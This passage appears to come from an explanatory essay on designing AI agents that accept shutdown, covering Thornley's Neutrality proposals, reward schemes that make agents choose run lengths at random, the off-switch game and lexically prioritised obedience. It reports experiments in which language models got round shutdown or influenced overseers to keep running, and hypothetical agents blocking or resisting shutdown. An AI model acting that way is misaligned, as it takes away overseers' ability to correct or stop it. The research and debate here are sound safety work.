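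Thornley discusses cases in which an agent might still block or resist shutdown. The agent might build a factory on top of its shutdown button because that was the most convenient site. He suggests having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident. The agent might also treat successful resistance as evidence of its own power. If it expects to make ten paperclips when it has resisted and survived to the second day, resisting is better for two-day runs and worse for one-day runs, so Neutrality doesn't settle the choice. Thornley answers that surviving after *hardly* resisting would be even stronger evidence of power. The agent would therefore put very little effort into resisting and would be very unlikely to succeed.

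Neutrality also doesn't cover many ordinary choices. Suppose an agent that wants to increase its user's bank balance can take $1 today, or invest and receive $3 tomorrow if it is still running. Taking the dollar is better if the run ends today, but investing is better if it ends tomorrow. Thornley therefore derives a stronger principle, Neutrality+, under which the agent adds up an option's expected utilities for each possible run length without weighting them by the lengths' probabilities. Taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

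The derivation assumes that the agent's preferences among lotteries of the same length satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so the expected-utility model fails only for preferences between lotteries of different lengths. Thornley describes the agent as acting like an expected-utility maximiser that is sure it can't affect its chances of shutdown.

Ignoring those chances can lead an agent to choose badly. If the investing agent had only a 1% chance of lasting until tomorrow, investing would bring in three cents on average and taking the money would bring in a dollar, but the agent would still score investing higher, at 3 to 2. Developers can train it to give later runs less weight, but a weight that suits one level of risk won't suit another.

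Thorstad compares a neutral agent to a man who decides not to pay his taxes because he will be richer for not having paid, whether or not he goes to jail. This reasoning ignores the fact that paying keeps him out of jail. Thornley considers a similar case, in which a car owner decides whether to pay a shady character to protect the car. He says that such reasoning fails there because the owner would rather pay and keep the windscreen intact than save the money and find it smashed. Thornley's agent has no such preference between a longer run and a shorter one, so it loses nothing it cares about by reasoning this way.

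This answers the charge that the agent is irrational, but an agent that is competent by its own standards may still serve its owner poorly. Thorstad describes an agent that could collect more coins by extending its run. The more coins the extra time would bring, the more the agent loses by choosing the length at random, and there is no limit to this loss.

### Training agents to choose at random

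Thornley and colleagues tested whether training can produce such preferences in simple agents that collect coins on a small grid. In their main example, a run lasts four steps unless the agent presses a button, which adds four more. The best coin the agent can reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. With an ordinary reward equal to the coin's value, the agent learns to press the button nearly every time.

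Their alternative pays less for lengths the agent has already chosen often. The agent plays a series of rounds on the same grid, and the reward for collecting a coin worth *c* in round *i* is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) · c/m,

where N is the number of earlier rounds in which it chose the same length, *k* is the number of possible lengths and *m* is the greatest coin value it could collect in a run of that length. They set λ to 0.9. Suppose the agent takes the long run in the first two rounds. In the third, collecting the best coin earns it 0.9 if it takes the long run again and 1/0.9, or about 1.11, if it takes the short one.

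An agent that remembered its earlier rounds could earn a high reward by alternating between the two lengths, but each choice would be predictable. The researchers therefore prevent the agent from seeing or remembering those rounds. They prove that the best policy is then to choose between the lengths at random, with equal probability, and collect as much as possible in the time available.

They measure neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of length,

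−Σ p(l) · log₂ p(l),

where p(l) is the probability of choosing length *l*. With two lengths, this is 1 for an even split and 0 if the agent always chooses the same one. They measure usefulness by the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, where "available" means available in a run of the length it chose. They trained ten agents with each reward, for 131,072 rounds per agent:

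| | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Reward that discounts repeated lengths | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The new agents learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary ones. But this definition of usefulness doesn't count the loss that worries Thorstad. An agent that always chooses the longer run can collect 3 coins each time, while one that chooses the longer and shorter runs equally often averages 2.5, yet both can score 1 for usefulness.

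In larger tests, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. With one standard training method, the ordinary agents scored 0.67 for usefulness and 0 for neutrality, while the new agents scored 0.74 and 0.75. The ordinary agents did better on the training grids, so Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the new agents from fitting those grids too closely. They also trained a small language model on written versions of the task. In a separate test, the model could earn more by influencing a human overseer to let it run longer. It did so 91% of the time after ordinary training and 47% of the time after training with the new reward. An agent that picked a length by tossing a coin would do so about half the time, so this result alone doesn't show that the model had learned to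 avoid interference that requires a sacrifice.

A later account of the project, *Towards shutdownable agents*, describes a better test with two larger language models. In each of 500 questions, influencing shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score for every length of run, as in the paperclip table. A neutral model should never choose to influence shutdown in these questions.

| | Average probability of influencing shutdown | Questions where influencing was the likeliest choice |
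|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 62% | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 30% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | 42% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after training | 23% | 0% |

The effect carried over to lotteries, which is encouraging because the models had trained only on choices without chance. They were still far from neutral, since they had a 23% chance of giving something up to avoid shutdown, and for a neutral model that chance would be zero. Llama also became less likely to influence shutdown even when doing so would have raised its score for every length. It may have learned to avoid influencing shutdown rather than to ignore its timing, which might be just as safe but isn't what the theory describes.

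### Whether the gaps would last

A system that starts with these gaps in its preferences might lose them. Ordinary reinforcement learning pushes an agent toward losing them, because when the agent can always tell what state it is in, some policy without random choices will earn as much as any other. If developers first trained an agent to be neutral about how long it runs and then trained it on month-long projects for profit, the second stage could teach it to prefer longer runs. Nobody has tested whether neutrality would survive this. Developers can combine the reward that discounts repeated lengths with a reward for profit, but they would have to keep using the discount.

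Repeated choices also threaten Thornley's proposal, through money pumps and trammelling. He relies on the agent to avoid money pumps by making a plan and sticking to it. The proposal also doesn't guarantee that a neutral agent won't build helpers that resist shutdown. Thornley expects the agent to copy itself instead, because copying is easy and produces more neutral agents, while changing a copy's preferences without damaging its abilities would be difficult.

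Another possible objection is that none of this requires incomplete preferences, because anything an agent does maximises some utility function. We could describe the neutral paperclip maker as an ordinary maximiser that thinks it has a 50% chance of each length whatever it does. Allowing shutdown is then worth 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 3 = 2 and resisting is worth 0.5 · 0 + 0.5 · 2 = 1, so it allows shutdown. Thornley even says that his agents' preferences are complete once the agents are deployed, because every option is then a lottery over the same lengths.

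The two descriptions fit the same choices but suggest different designs. A maximiser that falsely believes it can't influence its shutdown might correct that belief after seeing a few other systems avoid shutdown, and then start resisting. A neutral agent already knows it can influence its shutdown, so the same evidence gives it no reason to change its behaviour.

Another redescription uses history-based utility. An agent could have complete preferences and strongly dislike tampering with its shutdown button. Thornley's first theorem wouldn't apply to this agent, because it would care about whether it had interfered, which violates the theorem's last condition. Thornley accepts that such an agent is possible but thinks it would be hard to train. Trainers would have to distinguish avoiding shutdown by manipulating the user, which counts as resistance, from avoiding it by pleasing her, which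 doesn't, and that distinction depends on what people want. They can reward neutrality just by observing how long each run lasts. Cullen and colleagues admit that neutrality might still be as hard to instil reliably as good values, and they plan to test this.

### Asking the agent to shut down

Thorstad objects that Thornley's first theorem leaves out the request to shut down. His dog prefers to eat the disgusting things it finds on walks, but drops them when he tells it to. An AI system might likewise prefer to keep working and still stop when someone asks. The request is evidence that carrying on would do harm. It also means that histories can now differ in whether the agent ignored a request, and an agent that respects people's wishes will care about that difference.

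Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the point about evidence precise in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot can carry out an action, switch itself off, or defer to a human who can let the action go ahead or switch the robot off. The robot wants whatever the human wants but is unsure what that is. Suppose it thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −20, and it knows that she can tell which:

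| The robot's choice | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 · 10 + 0.4 · (−20) = −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Defer to the human | 0.6 · 10 + 0.4 · 0 = 6 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never has an incentive to disable its off switch if the human who can use it decides rationally. Deferring to her is best because she will let an action go ahead only if it is good. This robot has complete preferences and maximises expected utility. It accepts shutdown because it doesn't know exactly what its goal requires and thinks the human does.

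The result weakens if she makes mistakes. If she judges wrongly one time in ten, deferring is worth 0.6 · 0.9 · 10 − 0.4 · 0.1 · 20 = 4.6, and the robot still defers. But if it becomes 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 8.5 and deferring 8.45, so it acts without her. A robot that learns more about people's preferences can therefore become less willing to let them correct it.

The philosopher Sven Neth argued in 2025 that the result depends on contestable assumptions about learning and choice. The robot has to expect the human's decision to reveal what she really prefers, but it might think she misunderstands her own interests. It also has to value what it can learn from her. An expected-utility maximiser never expects to do worse by getting free information that it will use well, but agents with other attitudes to risk sometimes expect to do worse.

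For example, if the human judges wrongly one time in five, an expected-utility maximiser in the original example values deferring at 3.2. The risk-weighted agent from the Allais example, with r(p) = p², values it at about −0.8 because it gives more weight to the 8% chance that she lets a harmful action through. It would switch itself off without consulting her. That mistake is harmless, but an agent that gives extra weight to the best results can mistakenly act when a maximiser would defer.

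A more basic problem, according to Thornley and colleagues, is that the robot must already have the goal of satisfying the human's preferences. Developers who knew how to give it that goal would have solved much of the problem that shutdown was supposed to guard against. Thorstad thinks a much weaker concern for people would be enough to make a system stop when asked. He gives the example of his dog, which often disobeys him but won't eat him. Similarly, a system that doesn't do everything we want could still stop when someone urgently warns it of a catastrophe.

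Experiments offer some evidence about whether AI models allow themselves to be shut down when asked. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When they were instructed to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply.

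The large effect of the instruction supports Thorstad's distinction between what a system does by default and what it does when asked. But a model loses very little by stopping halfway through some maths problems, so these results are weak evidence about how a system would behave if shutting down meant abandoning something it cared about.

### Giving shutdown absolute priority

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that a safe system needs all three. Non-Archimedean utilities allow one thing to matter infinitely more than another, which violates the continuity axiom.

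Their argument for uncertainty extends the off-switch game by letting the robot learn what a human wants from her choices between options. They prove that if she is fully rational, the robot will always stay under her supervision. If she is rational only within the limits of her abilities, it will do so only if it tracks how unsure it is about her utilities. A system that learned a single best guess and treated it as certain wouldn't defer.

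They use incomplete preferences to represent the *human*, whereas Thornley wants the machine to have them. Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer, without letting them say that they can't compare the two. Suppose a shop's customer-service manager can't rank an immediate refund against asking the customer to return the product first. If she has to choose, she may pick the immediate refund on Monday and the return on Tuesday. A system that assumes she has complete preferences will treat the reversal as an error. If it sees many such reversals, it will conclude that she is unreliable and have less reason to defer to her. Letting her answer "I can't compare these" would remove this false evidence of unreliability.

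Continuity creates a problem when the system has to weigh shutdown against its work. Benavoli and colleagues first assume that the human's preferences about shutdown don't depend on her preferences about the task, so the system can add a utility for each. If shutting down is worth 5 units, the system will shut down when its work is worth less than that and carry on when it is worth more, whatever she has told it. They conclude that the value of shutdown has to depend on her instruction, so that shutting down is better when she says "shut down" and staying on is better when she says "don't".

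This still isn't enough if obedience has a finite value. If obeying is worth 100 units, a system whose work is worth 1,000 will ignore an instruction to shut down. Benavoli and colleagues therefore give obedience lexical priority, as in Hausner's lists of utilities. The value of the work then matters only when options are equally obedient, so no amount of work can justify evading shutdown.

Such a system has the same problem with small risks as Barrington's absolute constraints do. It might spend every day testing its off switch to make disobedience slightly less likely, unless its designers added something like his rounding.

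Thornley's agent and an agent that puts obedience first and work second both allow shutdown, but they violate different axioms. Thornley's agent has incomplete preferences because it does not rank runs of different lengths, though it keeps continuity among runs of the same length. The obedient agent can rank every pair of options, so its preferences are complete and it violates only continuity. The choice between them depends partly on what developers can train. Run length is easy to measure, while obedience requires the system to recognise an instruction and understand what would count as evading it.
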